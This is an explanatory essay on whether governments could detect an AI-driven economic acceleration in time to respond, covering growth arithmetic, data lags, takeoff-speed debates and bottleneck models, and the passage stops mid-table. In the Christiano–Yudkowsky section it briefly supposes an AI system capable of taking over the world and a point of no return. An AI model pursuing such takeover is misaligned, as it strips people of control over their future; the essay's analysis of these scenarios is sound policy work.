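# Would policymakers see an AI-driven economic acceleration in time to respond?

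## What an economic acceleration is, and what responding in time requires

An economic acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate at which an economy's output grows. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution, when output per person in Britain began to climb decade after decade, having risen very little in the centuries before. Many economists and AI researchers think artificial intelligence could cause another by doing work that now requires people. They disagree about how large it would be, how quickly it would build up, and whether governments would notice early enough to do anything useful, such as taxing and sharing out the gains, supporting people who lose their jobs, or limiting AI development.

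### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is adjusted for price changes, so it rises only when the country produces more. Productivity usually means output per hour worked. Output can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. An AI-driven acceleration would come mainly from higher productivity, since AI may well reduce the hours people work. American statisticians quote quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A quoted rate of 4% means output rose by about 1% in three months.

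Growth compounds, which makes growth rates hard to judge by eye. The doubling time, the number of years output takes to double, is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 19% | 4 | 14 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
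| 100% | 1 | about 33,000 |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) advise first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, shown in the table's right-hand column, and then working back to the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes only 4.7% growth a year. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it has to be about 6% in each of the next ten to reach the same level. Published predictions cover most of the table. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15%, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* on 30% or more, and an Anthropic researcher who expects the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which they read as 100% a year. Their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5%.

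An economic acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate. For a year or two, a one-time rise in the level of output can look similar in the figures. Suppose an economy is growing at 2% and AI makes it 10% more productive, once, with the gain arriving over two years. Measured growth rises to about 7% for those two years and then returns to 2%. If AI instead raises growth from 2% to 4% for good, the change is harder to spot in the early data, but the economy overtakes the first one in the fifth year, and after ten years it is 21% larger than it would have been at 2% growth.

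### From an AI capability to a published figure

A new AI capability takes time to show up in GDP. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through the economy), and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides of the same title give the example of large language models, followed by code editors built on them, and then by individuals who make simple apps with those editors. The effect appears in government statistics only after use changes what firms produce and statisticians record the change.

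Even adoption is hard to measure. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question to cover any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*. The share was 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the Census series. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% figure to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with survey data on individuals, about 41% of whom reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

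Firms can also adopt AI well before it affects output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. The executives expected a total productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

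When output does change, national accounts may miss it for a while. A firm that adopts a new general-purpose technology spends staff time on retraining and redesigning work. This investment has value, but the accounts mostly don't count it as output, so the firm looks less productive than it is. Later the investment raises the firm's measured output, and its productivity appears to jump. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) model this in *The Productivity J-Curve* and conclude that official figures understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it afterwards. After including the uncounted investment tied to research, software and computer hardware, they estimate that the level of US productivity was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017.

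The last link is publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, normally issues three estimates for each quarter, the first about a month after the quarter ends, and the revisions can be large. BEA's release record, *GDP Price Index* (2026), shows its estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025 falling from 1.4% in February to 0.7% in March and 0.5% in April. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) now puts it at 0.2%. The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.4% in October to 4.3% in November, and *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) shows that a narrower measure of private demand was also revised up by 0.9 points.

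Sometimes the first estimate never arrives. After the government shutdown of 2025, BEA cancelled its October estimate for the third quarter and rescheduled the first figure for 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter had ended (BEA, 2025). Output had grown at 4.4% that quarter. More detailed surveys take even longer. The Census Bureau's profile of the 2024 economy, drawn from about 350,000 companies, came out in late November 2026 (Newsroom America, 2026).

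These delays do not simply add up, because some activity enters GDP early. Spending on a new data centre counts as investment during construction, before any customer has used its computers. This growth is real, but it is better evidence of what investors expect from AI than of what AI has done.

### The response window

Whether a government has time to act comes down to a subtraction:

**response window = last useful date − detection date − time policy needs**

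The last useful date is the latest day on which a measure could take effect and still work. In the most serious cases, it is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change how the transition turns out. The detection date is the first day on which data showing the change are available. If the time between the detection date and the last useful date is shorter than the time needed to put the measure into effect, the government will be too late even if it starts work the day the data appear. The last useful date differs between measures. More generous unemployment benefits still help people after layoffs have begun, but a rule about how companies may develop a certain kind of AI system does little once they have built it.

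Policymakers need time to recognise an acceleration, decide on a response and implement it. This split goes back to Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), which divided the total delay into the lag between the need for action and its recognition, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and effect. Friedman's first lag includes the wait for data. The detection date already covers that wait, so recognition has to start when the data are published, or the subtraction would count the same months twice.

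Recognising a turn in the economy can take several quarters because quarterly figures jump around. Collecting and revising the data adds another one to six months, according to a Macmillan economics textbook. How long a decision takes depends on who makes it. A central bank can change interest rates in less than a day, while an American tax change has to go through both houses of Congress and the president. *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, compares the whole process to steering a large ship, which turns long after the pilot moves the rudder.

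A policy can be slow to take effect even when the decision was quick. The same chapter estimates that a change in monetary policy takes about six months to affect the economy. Friedman suspected that the tools governments can use fastest generally take longest to work. Government purchases, by contrast, take longest to start but affect employment almost at once. He called this reasoning conjectural.

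Policymakers can shorten the first part by forecasting or by writing the response into law beforehand. Friedman allowed that an accurate forecast would make the recognition lag negative, but he thought little of forecasters' record, and they have sometimes been badly wrong since. In November 2007 professional forecasters expected American unemployment to be 5.0% a year later, and it reached 6.9%. A response already written into law doesn't depend on a forecast. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays out more when more people lose their jobs, even if no one has yet recognised a recession. Economists call such arrangements automatic stabilisers.

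Friedman was writing about booms and slumps, and he worried mainly that late action would do harm, because the slump might have ended by the time the stimulus arrived. That danger is smaller with a lasting acceleration, which does not reverse by itself. Policymakers could still mistake a one-off gain for an acceleration, or act after the last useful date.

Two cases with invented numbers show how the subtraction works. In the first, growth starts to rise in month 0 and runs at 4% in the first year, 7% in the second and 12% in the third. The data show the rise by month 9, and every later release confirms it. Officials spend 9 months making sure it is not a blip, the legislature takes 6 months to pass a law, and a new agency needs 15 months to hire staff and write its rules, which adds up to 30 months of policy time. If the measure has to be working by month 36, the window is 36 − 9 − 30 =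 −3 months. By then the acceleration has been visible in the data for more than two years and the economy has grown by about a quarter, but the measure is still three months from working.

In the second case, nothing unusual appears in any data until month 40, when the change shows up in a report that companies must file by law. The last useful date is month 48. Years earlier, the legislature gave a regulator the power to act on such a report, so recognition takes one month, the decision another and implementation two. The window is 48 − 40 − 4 = +4 months, so the response comes in time despite the late signal.

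If a transition runs twice as fast, the time between detecting it and the last date when a response would still help shrinks by about half, but the legislature and the new agency take just as long to act.

### Gradual, visible, and visible in official figures

Discussions of AI and growth often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the transition would be gradual, whether anyone could see it happening, and whether it would show up in the measures that governments watch.

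A technology that improves at a steady rate can produce a sudden jump in GDP. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this point about "takeoff", the passage from AI with modest economic effects to AI with overwhelming ones. Suppose that AI's output starts at a thousandth of what people produce and triples every year, while human output stays flat. Total output grows by 0.2% in the first year, 0.6% in the second and 1.8% in the third, then by 5%, 15% and 39% in the next three. Growth in each of the first two years is smaller than the latest revision to American GDP.

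A change can also be obvious to some people without showing up in official figures. Even in a year when GDP growth looked ordinary, engineers at an AI company would know if AI systems had taken over most of their work, and customers would know what the newest model could do. A commenter on another forum post, *Heretical thoughts on AI*, drew this distinction when readers took weak economic effects as evidence for a sudden takeoff. The commenter replied that weak effects so far fit just as well with a slow takeoff that has few economic consequences.

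The words "slow" and "fast" add to the confusion because people define them differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes both definitions. Four years of 19% growth would count as slow by Christiano's test, although no large economy has a civil service used to working at that speed.

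### Two hypotheses

On the gradual hypothesis, the effects of AI build up over years or decades as firms turn capabilities into products, adopt them and reorganise around them. Growth rises in steps that statisticians can measure, with the usual delays and revisions, and the measured rise begins well before the largest effects. Supporters of this view differ widely about pace: Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, while Christiano's version allows world output to double in four years. But all expect less powerful AI systems to change the economy noticeably before the most powerful ones arrive, which would give governments something to react to.

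On the fast hypothesis, the acceleration begins inside a few AI companies. AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, and each improved system speeds up the next round. Researchers call this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion. Because the loop needs no new chips, years of progress could fit into months or less and leave little trace in investment, employment or output elsewhere. GDP might rise enormously later, but the statistics would show this only after the capabilities had arrived, and the last useful date for some policy responses could fall in between.

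## The argument that output accelerates in stages that can be watched

In a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano explained why he expected world output to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. He assumed that very powerful AI would eventually make output grow extremely fast, and wrote about the period just before that. He argued that some years before developers can build AI that raises growth to 100% a year, they will probably be able to build AI that raises it to something like 50%, so anyone watching the economy would see the 50% growth first.

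### Why weaker AI should show up in output first

A slightly worse version of a very useful machine is usually easier to build and still very useful, so competition gives someone a reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Christiano debates the post with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more sudden transition. In one passage they discuss, a hypothetical company raises some sum to train an AI system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a system that could transform the world but not take it over, and made absurd profits for six months. Christiano reasons similarly about deployment. Firms are slow to deploy today's AI and would be quick to deploy very powerful AI, so the time they take to deploy AI of intermediate power should fall somewhere in between.

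Yudkowsky's main objection is that having 95% of the ingredients need not produce even 10% of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies away if each fission triggers an average of 0.999 further fissions, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001. His main example is chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours but who have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

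Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change that would have greatly improved that ability could go unused for millions of years. AI developers do select for usefulness. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzee case to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions of units overnight, whereas a company that cares about profit would not have waited to open one.

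This seems to answer the chimpanzee example well, but the nuclear pile example less well, because the engineers there were trying as hard as they could and there was still a threshold. Christiano also makes an exception to his own view. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to what the systems can do, and then one day become willing.

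He accepts that AI will speed up its own development. He expects that people and AI together will at some point make AI progress twice as fast as people would alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. But around the time AI overtakes human researchers, he expects its impact to take about a year to double, rather than weeks. The run-up would be hard to miss. He mentioned Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production expanding fast enough to raise the price of its inputs, and total investment in the trillions. Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep most of this from raising GDP.

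When Christiano wrote the post, he put a 30% chance on output doubling in one year without first doubling over four years. In a later reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised this to 40–50%, while his probability for much more abrupt scenarios kept falling and was below 10%. Nearly all the added probability went to cases that narrowly fail his test, such as an economy that takes five years to double and then doubles in one. A finance ministry would hardly notice the difference between that and a case that narrowly passes. His odds are therefore a poor guide to how much time governments would have, which depends on how steeply growth rises.

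### How much warning a smooth acceleration gives

Suppose the growth rate g rises with the level of output Y, in proportion to Y raised to some power B. If B is 0, growth is constant. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Output grows at rate g, so the growth rate itself grows at rate B × g, which gives dg/dt = Bg². This means that 1/g falls by exactly B each year, and the time growth needs to climb from g1 to g2 is

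**lead time = (1/B) × (1/g1 − 1/g2)**

As growth rises from 4% to 20%, 1/g falls from 25 to 5. This takes 20 years if B is 1 and 4 years if B is 5.

| B | Years from 4% to 20% growth | Years from 20% to 100% growth | Length of the doubling just before the first one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 8 | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 2 years |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 years |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 32 years |

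The last column bears on Christiano's test. Each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next, so an economy on this path has a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling only if B is 2 or less. At B = 5, growth accelerates smoothly but still fails the test by a wide margin. The economy is then only 38% larger when growth reaches 20% than it was at 4%, compared with five times as large at B = 1. Smooth acceleration therefore does not by itself guarantee much warning.

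A standard explanation for why B might be positive is a feedback loop between ideas and output. For most of history, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when higher output stopped leading to more people. It would resume if firms could spend output on AI workers that also have ideas.

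Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* gives figures for estimating B during the period when the loop was working. Starting from the year 0, world output took about 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling time fell 67-fold over seven steps, which implies an average B of about 0.9. For the future, he sketched a similar run of doublings lasting 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, but had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In that sketch, growth averages 7% a year for a decade, 15% for the next five years and 41% for the two years after that, so governments would have 17 years of unusually fast growth in which to react before the one-year doubling begins.

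The pattern has not held recently. By Christiano's figures, the doublings after 1975 took 20 years or more, and a commenter on the post pointed out that world growth fell from around 6% in 1965 to around 3.5% while output doubled three times. Over that period B was, if anything, negative. Christiano regards extrapolating the older trend as speculative, but no more so than assuming that the slowdown of the last 40 years will continue forever.

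The formula also has a poor record in forecasting. If B is positive, output becomes infinite at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and put the date it reached infinity, Friday, 13 November 2026, in the title of their article. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted one to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004. The formula can describe a period of accelerating growth, but a forecaster still has to explain why they expect that period to begin and guess what will end it.

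### An economy in two parts

In Christiano's simplest picture of the transition, output does not feed back into growth. As in the earlier example, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. This time human output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, and AI output starts at 1.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
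| 1 | 103 | 3 | 106 | 5% |
| 2 | 106 | 9 | 115 | 9% |
| 3 | 109 | 27 | 136 | 18% |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 194 | 42% |
| 5 | 116 | 243 | 359 | 85% |

The first twelve months in which total output doubles begin about a quarter of the way through year 5. Output grows by a factor of 2.2 in the four years before that, so this economy counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet growth rises from 5% to 42% in only three years. If a government takes the 9% year as its signal and needs 30 months to get a measure working, as in the first of the invented cases above, the measure starts to work halfway through the year in which output grows by 85%.

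If AI output grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 a year, the first one-year doubling arrives without a four-year doubling before it. Christiano put the dividing line at roughly threefold growth and thought at the time that the economic output of general-purpose AI was growing faster than that. He still leaned slightly towards a slow takeoff because he expected several things to slow the growth of total output before it reached the critical stage.

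Two factors could delay faster AI progress. AI developers need computers and large experiments as well as researchers, so doubling the supply of research labour does not double the results. Part of AI's current growth also comes from rapid increases in investment, and investors cannot keep multiplying their spending once it reaches hundreds of billions. But progress could speed up sooner because most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. If half of AI's work went into improving AI, progress could speed up once AI matched millions of workers, long before it matched billions.

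The largest brake on his list is complementarity. Two kinds of work are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each makes the other more valuable, as a surgeon and an anaesthetist do. The table treats AI and human work as perfect substitutes. A formula in Hanson's paper relaxes this assumption by combining two parts of an economy, x and y, as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The parts simply add up when a = 1 and complement each other when a is below 1.

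Suppose a is ½ and AI output still triples each year, but starts at 0.02 instead of 1 so that growth in the first year is again 5%. Growth then runs at 5%, 6%, 9%, 13%, 19%, 29% and 44%. The climb takes six years instead of three because total output now depends on the square root of AI output, which rises by 73% a year. If a is below zero, human work puts a ceiling on total output, however much AI there is.

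Christiano thought it was clear that there would be some complementarity and that even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly. One source of complementarity is that AI systems handle short tasks better than long ones, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. Another participant in the same discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore. The length of the warning depends heavily on the degree of complementarity, which nobody has measured for AI systems much more capable than present ones.

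Continuous progress can still be fast by everyday standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous, but AI takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

In the two-part economy, anyone who counts AI output separately can see it tripling while it is still too small to show in GDP. Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue general-purpose AI earns before it becomes transformative. If that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, he thought a slow takeoff, by his own test, was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one values speculative investments in AI.

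### Has the world economy ever skipped a stage?

Christiano stated his test in a general form, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one and so on, so it can be checked against the past. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for any doubling that had no earlier doubling in at most four times as many years, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC was probably also too abrupt to fit this pattern, since it took 6,000 years and followed a period when output was growing so slowly that doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

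Both cases date from the spread of farming. The Industrial Revolution easily passes the test. In Christiano's list of doublings since the year 0, the sharpest drop in doubling time is from 600 years to 200, a factor of three. AI Impacts also considered the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled after 1,200 years with no net doubling. They did not count this case because an earlier doubling had been quick enough, and because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

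Of the two great accelerations on record, one came in stages by this measure and the other apparently did not. This shows that an acceleration can skip a stage, but two cases are too few to say how likely that is. The test also covers only the order of events in the output figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author for the AI Impacts search, has argued that the point of no return could come before output accelerates at all.

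The evidence for the farming case is also very thin. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that the economic historian Bradford DeLong built the series from recent GDP data, estimates of historical population and crude estimates of income per person. For early periods he inferred income from the rate of population growth, so the "output" figures for 5000 BC are population figures combined with an assumption about how income relates to population growth. For dates before 10,000 BC he relied on a single source, then about forty years old. Hanson replaced that source with estimates based partly on genetic evidence, and had 54 data points to cover two million years.

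With so few points, many curves fit. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth wrote that "the data are so bad" that mathematics may add little to verbal argument, and added that any curve fits if the modeller attributes every departure from it to error. The figures for the last few centuries are better, so the Industrial Revolution is the more trustworthy precedent. It is also the more reassuring one, but it is a single case.

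### How long the passages between growth rates took

Hanson sees the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with transitions between them, rather than one continuous acceleration. In his preferred version of the model, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering and every 909 years under farming. The underlying doubling time of the industrial economy is 6.3 years. Actual output has been doubling about every 15 years because, in this model, the transition from farming to industry is still under way. Each mode of growth is over a hundred times faster than the one before.

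He used the formula for combining two parts of an economy to measure how abrupt each transition was. For the switch from hunting to farming, he estimated a at 2.4, which means that farming mostly displaced hunting. This is plausible, since the two competed for land and labour. For the switch to industry, he estimated 0.094, which implies that farming and industry strongly complemented each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology then improved farming.

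In the two-part economy, with AI output still tripling each year, the speed of the acceleration depends heavily on which precedent AI follows. Growth climbs from 5% to 42% in about 15 months if the value is 2.4, but takes about 31 years if it is 0.094. It is unrealistic to expect AI output to keep tripling for 31 years, but the comparison shows why people who agree about how fast AI is improving can disagree completely about the economy.

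Complementarity helps less if the new part of the economy grows fast enough. Hanson simulated a future transition as gradual as the industrial one, but assumed that the new mode would again be over a hundred times faster than the old, with output doubling every 2.3 weeks. In the first year with a noticeable effect, arbitrarily set at 2041, the growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value. If growth had been 4.7%, that would be an extra 0.3 percentage points, which could easily disappear when the statistics are revised. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years up to 2040. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* gives a similar schedule, with annual doubling within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations and perhaps a million-fold increase in the two years after that.

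There are good reasons to discount Hanson's numbers. One of his methods implies that the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, and another puts it around 2070. He also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler model, which adds the modes together, implied that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he prefers implied 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode around 2060 instead of 2020. Timing matters most to a government trying to plan, but Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

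Hanson's account of what comes before a transition is more useful. A new mode of growth should exist on a small scale, already at its own fast rate, well before it affects total output. Around 1750, world output was doubling about once a century, but the number of scientific journals had begun to double every 15 years, close to the pace the whole economy reached two centuries later. An observer in 1800 who knew what to count could have seen this. But Hanson notes that fast-growing parts of an economy are common, and that almost all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. An observer who raised the alarm at each one would nearly always have been wrong.

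Hanson also notes that each transition took much less time than output had previously needed to double. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, very roughly a third of the farming era's doubling time of about 900 years. At that ratio, a transition from today's 15-year doubling time would take about five years. The switch to farming took a few millennia, roughly 1% of the earlier doubling time of about a quarter of a million years. At that ratio, the next transition would take about two months.

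## The argument that slow adoption and bottlenecks leave years to adjust

The two-part economy above assumes that AI output triples every year. Many economists doubt that better AI systems would raise output nearly that fast, including some who expect AI itself to keep improving very quickly. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun and will continue, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. If they are right, governments have about a decade to see what AI can do while the economy changes at a pace they might keep up with.

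### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. Normally, each machine added to a fixed workforce raises output by less than the one before. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, output can grow in step with the stock of machines. Whether that growth is explosive depends on how much the machines produce. If a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, people reinvest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out annually, the economy grows by 15% a year for as long as these conditions hold. If it takes $3.50 of machines to produce a dollar of output a year, a conventional figure for the United States, growth is only 0.7%.

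In practice, Moll and Imas argue, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. One is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. If AI makes a quarter of the economy grow by 15% a year while the rest grows by 2%, total growth is about 5%. Earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

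For growth to accelerate, people must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. An industry that takes 20% of all spending and grows by 50% a year adds 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If its products become so cheap that its share of spending falls to 4%, the same 50% adds only 2 points. The money goes to things that AI has not made cheap, and Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs.

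Someone also has to buy the output, and firms won't invest in producing it unless they expect enough buyers. Moll and Imas stress that AI is different from a million new workers joining the economy, partly because AI systems don't spend wages as new workers do.

The remaining two assumptions are that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value, and that AI automates research and development so thoroughly that technology improves explosively. A serious attack can halt production, and fear of one can make firms slower to connect AI to important systems. Research matters because automating existing work gives a one-off gain, and growth can stay high afterward only if technology keeps improving unusually fast.

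If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. Moll and Imas give no such probabilities, and the conditions are clearly not independent, since AI that could automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. A year or two of very fast growth also may not need all five. The most extreme scenario in the Anthropic model described below reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from faster research.

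### Why the slowest task limits the total

The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that people still have to do "weak links" because they limit output however fast the other tasks become. A consultant might spend four hours interviewing people for each report and four hours writing it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, a report takes 4.4 hours instead of eight, and the consultant produces 1.8 times as many. Even if AI makes the writing instantaneous, the consultant produces only twice as many, because the interviews still take four hours.

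The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. If AI does a share s of the work at no cost and people do the rest at their old speed, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s). The last column of the table assumes that AI takes over another 2% of all work every year.

| Share of work AI does | Output (without AI = 1) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% |
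| 80% | 5 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 25% |
| 96% | 25 | 100% |

Automating the first half of the work takes 25 years and only doubles output, while going from 96% to 98% automated takes one year and also doubles it. The growth rate rises in proportion to output, as in the B = 1 case of the earlier lead-time formula. Weak links therefore leave a lot of time to adjust at the start but very little at the end.

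A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and semiconductors. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an essay from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, expects AI's economic effects to be slow at first, partly because growth has been so steady. Jones still thinks AI is likely to change the economy profoundly over several decades, and that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links that limit output.

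The time left to adjust depends largely on whether automation continues at its past pace. Jones and Tonetti simulate the future once with the pace they measure across American private business and once with the much faster pace of the computer industry, but nobody knows which is the better guide to AI.

Research has weak links as well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones explain how growth can depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and apply this to the production of ideas. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a scientist who has to summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes, and who would still have to do the pipetting even if AI summarised every paper ever written.

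### Who would buy the output

Economists usually look for bottlenecks in production. Diane Coyle complains in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that few studies examine what the higher productivity will be for, although growth comes from satisfying people's needs and wants.

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how weak consumer demand could hold AI back. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of it, so consumption falls as a share of output and investment rises. But firms invest to sell something later, and the consumer market they are investing for is shrinking relative to the economy. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, firms that foresee the smaller market may find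 it unprofitable to automate the next task, so productivity stalls even though the technology would allow further gains.

Suppose, as an invented example, that workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40%. If workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, consumption drops from 70% of output to 62.5%. But if output also rises by a third, consumption still grows by about 19%. A shift in income from workers to owners can therefore slow growth a good deal without reversing it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works through several models and similarly concludes that contraction requires unrealistic assumptions, but that displaced workers' lost spending could push AI-driven growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

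A demand bottleneck should give a government little comfort, because it would keep growth modest only after workers had begun losing income, which is the harm that income support is meant to relieve. If the government supported incomes, it would also loosen the bottleneck and let automation speed up.

### Organisations and the people in them

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see institutions as the main bottleneck. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They contrast this with the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside.

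Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, summarises an example from medicine in which AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. To use invented figures, if discovery took three years and trials seven, instant discovery would shorten the wait for a new drug from ten years to seven. Neely says the constraints within firms are approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms, some of which exist for good reason.

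This fits the survey of executives described earlier, whose firms had mostly adopted AI without seeing an effect. The length of such a delay is less certain. Factories had to replace heavy equipment to use electricity, whereas firms can get a new AI model over the internet the day it is released. They still have to reorganise their work around it, and no one has measured how much of that reorganisation AI itself could do.

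Kapoor and colleagues think the bottlenecks can change, and want some of them removed. They call for serious institutional reform so that AI's benefits arrive, and for more investment in resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. If governments and firms follow the call for reform, they will deliberately shorten the delay, and it will then matter a great deal whether they have used the time to build resilience.

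### Three paths to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) express these disagreements as numbers in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper they wrote for the Anthropic Institute. The institute is part of Anthropic, which Jones joined as a paid employee while on leave from Stanford. Their model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. The user chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how much of that use replaces workers, how many new tasks for people appear, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when AI affects 14% of tasks and people use it in a tenth of the cases, so it takes part in 1.4% of all work.

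| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
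| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

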